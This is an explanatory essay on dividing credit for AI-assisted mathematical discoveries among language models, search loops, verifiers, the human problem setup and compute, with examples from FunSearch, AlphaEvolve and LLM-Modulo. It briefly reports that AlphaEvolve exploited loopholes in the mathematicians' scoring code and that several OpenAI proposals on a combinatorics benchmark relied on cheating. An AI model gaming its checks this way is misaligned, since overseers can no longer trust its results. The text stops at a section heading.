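# Crediting AI discoveries: the language model, the search loop, the verifier and the people who set the problem

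## The parts of a discovery system and three meanings of credit

Large language models are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to produce similar text. Since 2023 researchers have used them to obtain new results in mathematics and computer science, often by placing the model inside a larger automatic system. The system prompts the model for many candidate answers, runs a program that checks or scores each one, and uses the scores to choose what to request next. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for computer programs this way. Its AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program can check every step. News reports usually describe a success as "AI discovers X". It is harder to determine how much of the credit for X belongs to the language model. A further claim, that the model generalizes, depends on the answer.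 A model generalizes if it succeeds on problems that differ in kind from those in its training data.

### One run and its five contributors

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) explains what a person has to supply, using the example of a mathematician who wants the largest possible graph (a set of points joined by lines) with a certain property. The mathematician supplies a scoring function and a starting program. The scoring function runs a candidate program, checks whether the graph it builds has the property, and returns the graph's size as the score. The starting program must be complete but can be as crude as a function that returns a constant.

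From there the run is automatic. A controlling program picks one stored program to improve and a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt. The model returns a change to the code. The controlling program applies the change, runs the scoring function on the new version, and stores that version with its score, so that better programs turn up in later prompts. After perhaps thousands of rounds, the mathematician takes the program with the best score. *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023) describes essentially the same cycle for the older system.

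Five things contribute to a discovery system's output. The *model* is the trained language model, apart from any program that calls it. The *search loop* is the program that repeatedly calls the model to generate candidates and selects which to keep, combine or feed back. The *verifier* is the procedure that automatically checks or scores a candidate; in some systems it is a proof checker. The *problem setup* consists of the choices people make before the run about which problem to pose, how to express it, what to score, and what hints and starting code to give. The *compute budget* is the number of model calls and the machine time for each check. *Scaffolding* commonly means everything automatic around the model at run time: the search loop, verifier, tools, memory and rules for selecting answers.

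The setup is easy to overlook because it happens before the run begins. It fixes the search space, which is the set of candidates the system can propose, and it takes real work. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, users of the commercial version must supply working code and evaluation metrics, and a plain-language description of the problem is not enough on its own. The computing budget is also easy to overlook. In the large AlphaEvolve study *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), each check had a fixed time limit, so the total processor time for checking grew in proportion to the number of model calls.

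The borders between the five parts are not fixed. A scoring function is part of the problem setup when a person writes it and part of the verifier when it runs. The border between model and search loop has also moved. In AlphaEvolve, the model only proposes candidates inside a loop that engineers designed. *AgentDiscover* (2026) lets an agent, a model that acts over many steps with tools, run the search itself, and keeps a verifier to score the results. The model there makes choices that the search loop makes in AlphaEvolve, although some scaffolding remains, such as a periodic reset of the agent's context.

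### Cause, recognition and ability

"Who gets the credit?" combines three questions. The causal question is which part made the difference to the result. The question of recognition is who deserves thanks, authorship or a prize. The third question is what the result shows about the model's ability. A case from October 2026 shows how much the answers can differ.

For *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026), Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues collected 29 open problems in algebraic combinatorics, a field that studies, among other things, what the coefficients of certain polynomials count. They wrote code for the objects in each problem and a checker for proposed solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had two hours per problem in the mathematicians' scaffold and produced nothing that passed both the checker and a second review by a language model. OpenAI then tried its internal models and returned proposed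 solutions to 21 problems, of which the mathematicians consider 10 genuine.

OpenAI used both a stronger model and its own inference scaffold, so at least two of the five contributors changed at once. The comparison therefore cannot establish that the stronger model made the difference. Answering the causal question takes an experiment that changes one part and keeps the others fixed.

Recognition does not simply follow from causation. No run succeeds without processors, for example, but nobody proposes them as co-authors. Cainelli and colleagues list three kinds of contribution in their own case: problem selection, scaffold building and inference; the company's training of the models; and "digestion", in which people turn a badly written machine proof into something that others understand. They want mathematicians to give more weight to choosing problems and to digestion. The *Leiden Declaration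 on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group drew up after a conference at Leiden University, goes further and reserves credit and responsibility for humans. One of its reasons is that models trained on published mathematics often fail to cite the people whose work they recombine. The five contributors do not include those people separately. A causal account counts their work as part of the model, but an account of recognition should arguably treat it separately.

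*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a report on AI-guided proofs in Banach space theory, warns that researchers who expect less credit for assisted results may stop disclosing the assistance, which would remove the information needed to answer the causal question. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which gives advice for information theorists, recommends describing the principal components that AI helped to develop, because labels such as "AI-proved" and "human-proved" hide decisive contributions by the other party, such as a human's reduction or a machine's lemma.

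Ability has to be inferred from performance. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what being capable means. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, cited in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), propose one such theory, that a system can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On that account, a model that finds a proof once in a thousand attempts lacks the ability, while a system that makes several thousand attempts and recognizes the correct proof may have it. The inference also depends on what the system started with. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) contrasts a system that has access to all existing mathematics and must go beyond it with an imagined "MathZero" that receives only the foundations and must rediscover the rest.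 Both would count as autonomous discovery, but success at one would be weak evidence about the other.

### Coverage, and what a verifier adds to it

The gap between one attempt and a thousand has a simple formula. Suppose that a single answer from the model is correct with probability p. It is wrong with probability 1 − p, and k independent answers are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one is correct is therefore

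coverage = pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p = 0.001, the same model reaches a coverage of about 1% with ten samples and about 63% with 1,000.

In practice p is unknown. The standard estimate, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where n is the number of answers drawn (at least k), c is the number of those that are correct, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one correct answer. If one of 200 answers is correct, the estimate for k = 100 is 50%.

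*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives coverage for a whole benchmark as the average of the formula over the problems, so the average success rate alone does not determine it. If half the problems on an invented benchmark have p = 0.002 and the other half have p = 0, the average success rate is still 0.001, but coverage at 1,000 samples is only about 43% and cannot exceed 50% however many samples are drawn. According to the same paper, further training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256, so whether training made a model "better" can depend on which of the two is measured.

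Very high coverage can be uninformative if it takes too many samples. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Monkeys* that any model which gives every possible text a non-zero probability reaches perfect coverage with unlimited samples. Random typing would also reach it. Coverage is more informative at a practical number of samples, where models differ. In the paper's experiments, the small model Gemma-2B solved 7.1% of a set of competitive programming problems within 10,000 samples per problem, while no model in the Pythia family solved any.

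Coverage alone is also useless to someone who wants the answer, because the correct answer is mixed in with many wrong ones. A verifier solves this by picking out the correct one. Without a verifier, taking more samples barely improves the result. When Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer school-competition mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, selection by majority vote or by a reward model (a second network trained to rate answers) improved at most from 40.50% to 41.41%. Those models are old, but the gap remains. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), on a hard set of 441 problems, a trained selection method recovered only 12.54% of the distance between majority voting and full coverage at 16 samples. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) states as a theorem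 that more samples make a good candidate more likely to appear but no easier to recognize. The information needed to recognize it has to come from something other than more samples.

The quality of that information limits how well the search can do. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that false positives, wrong answers that pass the tests, limit what resampling can achieve. If p = 0.001 and the verifier accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, the first answer to pass is correct only about half the time, however many samples the budget allows. Proof checkers nearly eliminate false positives for a given formal statement, but they do not establish whether the statement captures what people wanted to know. In the combinatorics benchmark, a rule can match every coefficient and still be an arbitrary assignment that explains nothing, and at least 4 of OpenAI's 21 proposals relied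 on some form of cheating. Cainelli and colleagues therefore treat passing their checker as necessary but not sufficient, and leave the final judgement to a mathematician.

The formula assumes independent samples, but a search loop makes them dependent by design, because each prompt includes the best earlier attempts. Suppose that a solution needs two ideas, that the model hits on each with probability 0.03 per call, and that the verifier gives partial marks for the first. Independent sampling needs both ideas in one answer, which takes about 1,100 calls on average. A loop that keeps the first idea and then looks for the second needs about 67. This advantage disappears if the verifier gives no partial marks, because an attempt with only the first idea then scores no better than one with neither. The loop's value therefore depends in part on how people designed the score. Plain sampling with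 an equal budget is the natural baseline for any claim about what a search loop contributes.

### Why the shares do not add up

Researchers usually answer the causal question by ablation, in which they remove or replace one part of the system and measure the change in results. This shows whether the part matters, but generally not what share of the result to attribute to it.

In an invented example, a system has two parts, a model and scaffolding. The model alone scores 0.1. The scaffolding, with random proposals in place of the model's, scores 0.4. Together they score 1, and with neither the score is 0. Removing the model therefore lowers the score by 0.6, and removing the scaffolding lowers it by 0.9. As shares of the credit, these drops would add up to 1.5, more than the full score of 1.

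| Method | Model | Scaffolding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part on its own | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Loss when the part goes | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.0 |

Measuring each part on its own leaves out the 0.5 that appears only when both are present, and ablation counts it twice. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages a part's marginal contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. The model adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, which averages to 0.35. The scaffolding adds 0.4 or 0.9, which averages to 0.65. The two shares add up to the correct total of 1.0 because the rule splits the joint 0.5 equally between the parts.

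Ablation takes the rest of the system as given, which suits an engineer deciding whether to drop a component. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which the parts could be added, a fairness convention that no experiment can confirm. It also depends on how the parts are divided. If the scaffolding is split into search loop and verifier, and neither adds anything without the other, the model's share falls from 0.35 to about 0.27. The measured scores do not change, but the model now shares the joint gain with two partners instead of one.

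Credit also depends on what "removed" means. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the Shapley formula to modules of language-model agents, but replaces each removed module with a version that runs on a fixed, weaker model, Llama3-8b-instruct, instead of deleting it. This is sensible because an agent with no planner may crash, but the resulting numbers measure improvement over that particular substitute. In the invented example, if the substitute is an older language model instead of random proposals, and the system then scores 0.8, the loss from removing the new model drops from 0.6 to 0.2.

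In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, rather than removing one component at a time. On a question-answering benchmark, adding instructions for structured reasoning to tool use alone lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding them when planning and reflection were also present raised it from 0.160 to 0.254. Removing a component from the full set and testing it on its own could therefore give effects with opposite signs. The reversal is weak evidence, though, because it comes from a single random seed, and the 0.254 configuration averaged only 0.170 over ten seeds. Tool use accounted for 70% of the total absolute Shapley value, but as Liu acknowledges, the tool component also contained the command for submitting an answer, so part of its apparent value comes from being able to submit at all.

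Two of the five contributors fit these methods badly. The compute budget is a quantity that can't be switched off, so the useful experiment is to plot results against different budgets. Removing the problem setup eliminates the entire result in any system, because there is nothing left to score, so that test is uninformative. An experimenter can instead replace one formulation of the problem with another, keep the model and the loop fixed, and measure how much the results change.

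## The case for crediting the search, the checker and the people who set the problem

Less than a month after FunSearch appeared in *Nature*, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a detailed case against crediting the language model. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024), he classifies FunSearch's cycle as genetic programming, an older technique. In his account, the genetic algorithm does the searching, and the language model is a subroutine that supplies the mutations, or small changes to each program.

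### What one call to the model contributes

His main example is the cap set problem. The points in this problem are all the lists of n numbers in which each number is 0, 1 or 2, in a space where counting wraps round from 2 to 0. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three on a line, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be. The FunSearch team wrote a short program that sorts all the points by priority, then adds each in turn unless it would complete a line with two points already chosen. They also wrote the scoring function, which counts the points in the finished set. The model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. In each call it received two high-scoring versions and had to write another. For n = 8 the system found a cap set of 512 points, where the previous record was 496.

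According to Davis, nobody told the model which problem it was working on or what the surrounding program did, so anything it had learned about cap sets was irrelevant. He argues that even a machine with superhuman mathematical ability would have had no chance to use that ability in the model's place, because it would have seen only two priority functions and an implicit request for a third. He concludes that we can't infer anything about the model's mathematical knowledge or reasoning from FunSearch's success.

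The thought experiment shows that FunSearch is a poor test of mathematical ability, but not that the model has none. The thought experiment's premise also needs checking against the actual prompts, because a function name or comment that mentions cap sets would give a capable model a good deal of information even if the prompt asks no question.

Davis gives much of the credit to people, because he thinks they do the harder part. In his view, people write the program surrounding the priority function themselves because inventing a good new one is harder and more error-prone than inventing a priority function. FunSearch's developers hold the opposite view, saying that by fixing the surrounding program they leave the system the part that is usually hardest to come up with.

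Davis is most impressed by what the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg did with FunSearch's output. For large n, the largest cap set has roughly γ^n points for some constant γ. FunSearch raised the best lower bound on γ from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Ellenberg then read one of its programs, noticed a symmetry that nobody had recognized, and used it to narrow the search, which raised the bound to 2.2202. More than four-fifths of the total gain came after he narrowed the search. Davis assigns him 99.99% of the credit for this exchange. That figure is a judgement about recognition. It is hard to defend as a causal estimate, because Ellenberg found the symmetry in a program that the search had written and needed another search to exploit it. This is another joint gain with no unique division.

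### AlphaEvolve and the missing denominators

The argument that the model works blind is weaker for AlphaEvolve, because users can put explicit context into the prompt. Novikov and colleagues accordingly refer to the "creativity" of language models, while Davis refers to mutations. But the model's role within a single step is still narrow, since it cannot test an edit before returning it, look anything up, or compare several hypotheses, according to *Coding Agents*, a set of University of Virginia course notes.

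Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, focuses less on the model's role than on what Google DeepMind left out. The company reported improved solutions to 13 of "over 50" mathematical problems but published the statements of only those 13, saying it wanted to avoid clutter. One of the 13 is the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The proven upper limit there is 868, an especially wide gap, and Davis asks whether the team also tried other dimensions. If people ran the system on many variants and reported the one that worked, their selection contributed to the result.

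Davis also points out that the system has many settings. Users can adjust how the prompt varies, add feedback from a language model, or test candidates in stages of increasing difficulty. Finding good settings may take experience and many trials, and he could not tell how well the system works "out of the box". He asked DeepMind to publish the human time, the number of attempts with different settings, and the computing resources behind each result, including failures.

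Davis's complaint about narrowness is partly a dispute over words. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* calls AlphaEvolve "general-purpose". Davis says the same label in a *Nature* headline is the exact opposite of the truth. The label fits the range of subjects, but Davis is right that problems must take a narrow form, since a program has to be able to score every candidate. For example, Google Research's *AI as a research partner* reports that AlphaEvolve found unusual graphs with up to 163 points, which improved known results on how hard certain computational problems are in typical cases. Complexity theory was a new field for the system, but the task was again to construct a finite object that a program can check.

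Davis had doubted that FunSearch would work beyond its first four problems, and he accepts that the breadth of AlphaEvolve's results answers that doubt. He also calls the drop from millions of samples to thousands "remarkable and unexpected". That drop weakens the case for giving the search most of the credit, because a search that needs far fewer candidates is probably getting better ones. But DeepMind changed the loop and the prompts as well as the model, so we can't tell from the drop alone which change was responsible.

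### LLM-Modulo: the model guesses and the critics guarantee

Subbarao Kambhampati, a specialist in automated planning at Arizona State University, recommends designing systems with the same division of labour. He, Valmeekam and colleagues argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves, but are valuable as broad sources of approximate knowledge.

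Part of their evidence comes from Blocksworld, a standard test in which a planner must rearrange stacks of blocks using legal moves. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems. It solved only one after the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names, leaving the logic unchanged. Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program, so they suspect that GPT-4 was retrieving approximate versions of plans from its training data. On graph colouring, where neighbouring points must get different colours, GPT-4 did worse when it reviewed its own answers, because it failed to recognize correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

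Their proposed system, LLM-Modulo, works as follows:

1. A human expert, with the model's help, writes down the rules of the domain: which actions exist, what each one requires and what it changes. This happens once per domain. The user also fills gaps in the problem statement, once per problem.
2. The model proposes a plan.
3. A translator, which can be the same model, puts the plan into the format that each critic reads.
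4. The critics examine it. Hard critics test correctness, for example whether each action is possible when its turn comes. Soft critics judge style and may themselves be language models.
5. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt and the model tries again. If all the hard critics accept, the system returns the plan.

The feedback in step 5 can be a bare rejection, a list of errors or a suggested repair. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), which applies the design to travel planning, stops the loop when every critic agrees or after ten rounds. People deliberately stay out of the loop, because prompting takes time and a person who keeps prompting may steer the model towards the answer without noticing, as questioners did with Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic.

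In this design, soundness comes entirely from the hard critics, which ensure that every plan the system returns is correct under the stated rules. Completeness, meaning that the system finds a plan when one exists, depends on whether the model can propose the right candidates. Kambhampati and colleagues count FunSearch as work in the same spirit. FunSearch's developers give a similar reason for pairing their model with a systematic evaluator. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) notes that language models can make plausible but incorrect statements.

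### The filter argument

The separation of soundness from completeness leads to a general argument about what a verified success can show:

1. The system releases an answer only if the verifier accepts it.
2. The verifier accepts only correct answers.
3. Every released answer is therefore correct, however often the model is wrong and whether or not it can recognize its mistakes.
4. An outcome that would look the same with or without an ability is not evidence of that ability.
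5. A verified success therefore does not, by itself, show that the model could tell right from wrong.

Suppose that one model gives a correct answer nine times in ten and another once in a thousand. If a perfect verifier filters their answers, every answer that gets through is correct, whichever model produced it. The only visible difference is the average number of calls needed to get a correct answer, which is about 1.1 for the better model and 1,000 for the worse one.

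The second premise is an idealization. In the later AlphaEvolve study of 67 problems, for instance, the system was very good at finding loopholes in the mathematicians' scoring code, and the mathematicians had to close them. The premise does not require the verifier to be a conventional program, though. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) finds, in theoretical work, that a verifier that learns to check each step of a model's written reasoning can make the model more accurate if it has suitable guarantees. If that verifier is itself a language model, crediting it means crediting another trained model.

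The argument is valid when the verifier is reliable, but it supports a conclusion only about the model's judgement. We can infer little from it about where the good candidates came from, because a filter can only pass on what it is given. In Kambhampati's own experiments, the model's success rate on Blocksworld rose to 82% within 15 rounds with an external plan checker as critic, but reached only about 10% with the misleading names. The checker guaranteed every accepted plan in both cases, so the difference must come from what the model proposed. The results also support Kambhampati's doubts about generalization, since a change of vocabulary made the proposals much worse. The model can therefore be necessary to the result and still depend heavily on familiar material.

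Davis also leaves the source of the candidates largely unexplained. FunSearch's developers suggest that their system favours short programs and that this helps it with large problems. Davis finds this bias plausible, but sees no direct evidence for it and doubts it explains much. He notes that hand-written mutations did far worse than the model, though better than the developers had expected. His only explanation for why FunSearch worked on its four problems is that the model's idiosyncratic measure of similarity between programs must somehow suit them. He therefore concedes that the model contributes something, though how it does so remains unclear.

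Knowing the number of attempts makes it easier to judge the size of that contribution. If one model is right once in ten answers and another is right once in a thousand, the better model is 100 times as likely to succeed on the first call. It is only about ten times as likely to succeed at least once in 100 independent calls, and within 10,000 calls both models are almost certain to succeed. Readers can therefore tell very little about the quality of a model's proposals from a reported success with no attempt count, which is a good reason to take Davis's requests for data seriously.

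DeepMind researchers answered some of his questions. Pawan Kumar told him that FunSearch's best run on a problem related to cap sets reached the optimum after 1,732,100 calls. Alhussein Fawzi said the team had first tried using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to search for the mathematical objects themselves. This did not look promising, particularly on large problems, and the team had not tried reinforcement learning on programs. That is some evidence that the human decision to search for programs mattered, although an abandoned early attempt is a weak comparison.

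Other requests took longer to meet. By June 2025, as Davis acknowledges, Ellenberg and colleagues had applied FunSearch to two more classes of problems and, after what Ellenberg called "some serious work", released a version that mathematicians could use. An outside programmer had also released an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, which lets people without access to Google's system test the approach. The 67-problem study partly meets the request for a fuller list, because it includes problems on which AlphaEvolve only rediscovered the best known solution. But a longer list does not show the hours of human work or the discarded attempts behind each result. Even Kumar's figures cover only the best run, and the calls made in the other runs should be counted in the denominator too.

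### When the checking happens in training

The filter argument applies to systems that check answers at run time. Since 2024 developers have also used verifiers to train "reasoning models", which write a long intermediate text before they answer. Typically, the model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the texts that ended in correct answers more probable. The finished model can work without a verifier.

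Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, describe this as LLM-Modulo moved into the training phase, with the verifier's signal "compiled" into the model's parameters. They accept that such models are more accurate generators, but consider them brittle and overconfident and would still place them inside a system that checks their output. In experiments, models trained on the step-by-step records of search algorithms produced records of their own, and a significant fraction of these were invalid, even when the final answer was right. Training that rewards only the final answer does not guarantee that the steps are valid.

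Kambhampati restated his position in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026). He said one reason the best systems succeed is that ordinary software often guides them and verifies their output. For models that work alone, his hypothesis is "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this account, the model has absorbed so many examples of what solution steps look like that it can piece together a plausible result, and the intermediate text helps the way mumbling can jog a person's memory. He does not deny that the results are real, and he considers the matter unsettled.

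OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck rejects this account. In May 2026 one of the company's models solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, and Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that it had reasoned as a human would, without Lean. He also dismissed earlier experiments critical of AI reasoning, saying they reflected a training quirk in now-obsolete models. Outsiders have little evidence with which to test either claim, because OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the model's intermediate text. Two human experts produced that summary with the help of another OpenAI model.

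Kambhampati is right that verifiers helped train these models, but that doesn't mean the verifier should get the credit for what the model does afterwards. A teacher who marked a student's exercises deserves thanks for a good exam result, but the exam still shows what the student can do without the teacher. When no verifier runs, the first premise of the filter argument fails, and a correct proof counts as evidence about the model's own judgement. The strength of that evidence again depends on selection, because a company announces the proofs that survive expert review. Readers therefore need to know how many other problems the model attempted.

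## The case for crediting the model, and the case for crediting the whole system

Davis and Kambhampati both describe the language model as only producing candidates. Researchers who credit the model largely accept that description but think producing good candidates is the hard part.

### A space too large to search blindly

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* puts the search space for the eight-dimensional cap set problem at around 3^1600, a number with more than 760 digits. FunSearch got its results from roughly a million samples, so something must have steered it towards a tiny part of that space. Supporters of the model credit its training. Novikov and colleagues describe the model's main role in AlphaEvolve as digesting earlier solutions and proposing new, diverse ways to improve them. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, the mathematicians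 who ran the 67-problem study, write in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that the model makes informed edits based on the logic of the parent programs and the user's advice, and that these mutations are "not random character flips". Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), product managers at Google, market AlphaEvolve with a similar argument, that brute force can't cover the search spaces engineers face.

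Suppose a good program is m improvements away from the starting program, and each call to the model has probability q of producing the next improvement. A loop that keeps every improvement needs m/q calls on average, and q depends on the model. With 15 improvements and q = 1/200, the run takes about 3,000 calls. With q = 1/1,000,000 it takes about 15 million, and with q = 0 it never reaches the good program.

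In Latent.Space's 2025 interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown, who works on reasoning at OpenAI, makes a similar point about thinking time. He says a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years without getting better at it, and he thinks extra reasoning would have done almost nothing for GPT-2. He offers this as a judgement and cites no experiment.

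AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication illustrates what makes q large. The system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs when applied recursively. It started from a standard program that adjusts numbers step by step to reduce an error. In the example Novikov and colleagues print, 15 mutations changed the optimizer, added random noise to help the program explore, and introduced a penalty for entries that were not close to whole or half numbers. A programmer who trains neural networks would recognize most of these techniques. Random edits to the program's text would hardly ever produce working code for one.

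People also contributed to this example. They asked in the prompt for solutions close to whole numbers, and their scoring code rounded each entry to the nearest whole or half number. The model proposed the penalty term as a way to reach a goal that people had specified.

The size of the search space shows that blind enumeration would fail, but not that a language model was needed. Mathematicians had set the previous record without one, by combining cap sets from lower dimensions. FunSearch's human-written program also narrowed the search, because it could build only valid cap sets. The decision to search over programs probably narrowed it further, since program space may itself act as "a powerful prior for simplicity and structure", as Georgiev and his co-authors suggest. The model gets credit only for the narrowing that the setup doesn't explain. A fair comparison would keep the setup and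 replace the model with hand-written mutations.

A call to a language model also takes far more computation than a random change to a graph, so where scoring is quick, conventional search can make up for weaker candidates by testing many more of them. The 67-problem study addressed this with a "search mode", in which the model writes a program that looks for constructions. That program runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and may try millions of them. The system therefore still uses blind search, but the model designs it. This arguably raises the model's share of the credit, since each call now produces a search strategy instead of a single candidate.

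The users' limited expertise also supports crediting the model. The study improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 of its 67 problems and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team took a day or two per problem, though they weren't experts in many of the fields. The model is the most likely source of the knowledge they lacked, although the team found that AlphaEvolve did much better when an expert was using it.

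### Models that take over the scaffolding's work

Some researchers at AI companies go further and expect much of the scaffolding to become unnecessary. Latent.Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026) collects several of their statements. Brown recalls that engineers once chained many calls to models such as GPT-4o to get something like reasoning. Reasoning models then did the same from a single question, and the old scaffolding often made them worse. He expects today's scaffolds to become unnecessary too. Boris Cherny, who works on Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, calls its software "the thinnest possible wrapper over the model". He says his team rewrites it every three or four weeks and that it has become simpler.

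OpenAI's result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is the usual example from mathematics. Its model solved five of the six problems, and Scientific American reports that it worked without tools or the Internet. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes the method as general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, rather than the use of formal verification tools. Alexander Wei of the OpenAI team credited advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling", in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reposted. Test-time compute is the computing used while the model answers, so Wei credited the compute budget as well as the trained model.

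Discovery systems are also shifting work from the search loop to the model. The University of Virginia notes describe NVIDIA's AVO (March 2026), in which a coding agent takes over both choosing parent programs and editing them. Like AgentDiscover, AVO keeps some of the scaffolding.

Brown's history is good evidence about scaffolding that compensates for weak reasoning, because training can fix weak reasoning. A scoring function instead supplies measurements that the model did not have. A better model may need fewer of them, but nothing in Brown's example suggests that it will need none. OpenAI's own engineers seem to agree, at least about software. *Harness Engineering*, an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, quotes them as saying that their hardest challenges "now center on designing environments, feedback loops, and control systems".

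Commercial interest affects both sides of the debate. As Latent.Space points out, companies want to sell what they build, whether that is models or harnesses.

### Good proposals without understanding

A model can be a very useful source of proposals without understanding the problem. FunSearch's developers call the model the "creative core" of the system, but they also believe that it uses little context about the problem. They describe it as a source of diverse programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

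The specification file for the cap set run opens with the comment "Finds large cap sets", and the comment on the priority function also mentions the cap set. If the prompts included those comments, the model was given the name of the problem, contrary to Davis's claim that nobody told it what it was working on. The developers' own impression still supports Davis's broader point that mathematical knowledge played little part.

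A result from October 2025 shows how much human work can be needed to turn a proposal into a discovery. Jordan Ellenberg and four other mathematicians were studying permutations, the different orders in which a set of items can be arranged. The permutations between two others can form a network called a Bruhat interval, and the group wanted intervals that scored high on a measure of complexity. AlphaEvolve ran overnight and produced a program of about 50 lines. Ellenberg noticed that the program simplified to about five lines when the number of items was a power of 2. The mathematicians then worked out that its intervals were hypercubes, the higher-dimensional relatives of the cube. Ellenberg told Quanta Magazine that they had not asked AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes.

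His colleague Nicolás Libedinsky was more impressed by the model. After reading the text AlphaEvolve produced as it worked, he said that a human who wrote it would be extremely creative. Both reactions are reasonable. A program this regular is hard to get from blind mutation, but it could score highly without anything in the run recognizing the structure as a hypercube, and it was people who recognized it.

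The Kakeya problem in finite spaces, which is to find a small set of points containing a line in every direction, raises a similar doubt. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction matched a published one outside a three-dimensional part of the space, up to trivial changes of variable. Georgiev and his co-authors call this a great example of finding deep structure, especially since nobody had explicitly given the system the earlier paper. But the model may have seen that paper in training, and the result is about as consistent with retrieval as with rediscovery. More generally, Georgiev and his co-authors find that AlphaEvolve excels at constructions already within reach of current mathematics, but is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight.

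None of this lowers the model's causal share. A metal detector can be the reason someone finds a coin without having any knowledge of coins. The objection is to inferring that the model understands the mathematics from the fact that its proposals made the search feasible. That inference needs tests of the proposals themselves, such as Kambhampati's renamed Blocksworld problems.

### Why some people credit the whole system

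Latent.Space compares the dispute to an old question in finance about how much of the $3 million a trader makes is due to her skill, and how much to a seat in which any competent person would have made the same. Many engineers who build agents decline to divide the credit this way. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, calls the model "one input into a running agent". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent as a model plus everything around it that lets it act.

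Mathematicians sometimes include people in the system they credit. In IBM's *The mathematicians teaching AI to reason*, IBM researcher Lior Horesh describes a "postulator–verifier partnership", in which people define the properties they want and the AI proposes structures and checks them for consistency. Georgiev and his co-authors praise the model's mutations, but stress that combining human expertise with AlphaEvolve's computing power gave the best results overall.

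One reason to credit the whole system is that trained weights do nothing until a program, or scaffold, feeds them a prompt, samples an answer and decides when to stop. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues report that a model's efficiency on a benchmark can vary by a factor of 100 between scaffolds, and that the same scaffold can help one model and hinder another. If so, there is no neutral scaffold for measuring what a model can do "by itself".

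The same reasoning applies to failures. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models' performance collapses once puzzles pass a certain complexity, and suggested that this is an intrinsic limit. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025), Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan reply that features of the experiment confound this conclusion, and recast the collapse as an "agentic gap". Anyone who accepts that a poor setup can hide a model's ability should also accept that a good setup can make a model look more able than it is.

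Another, more practical reason to credit the whole system is that a result has the same effects whichever part produced it. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve developed a better scheduling algorithm for Google's data centres, simplified a circuit in the company's hardware accelerators and sped up the training of the language model it runs on. FunSearch's rules for packing items into bins are short programs that a company can use without any language model. An investor or regulator who has to plan for such effects needs to know what the complete system can do, and an estimate of the model's ability alone could badly mislead them.

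### The comparison with human tools and referees

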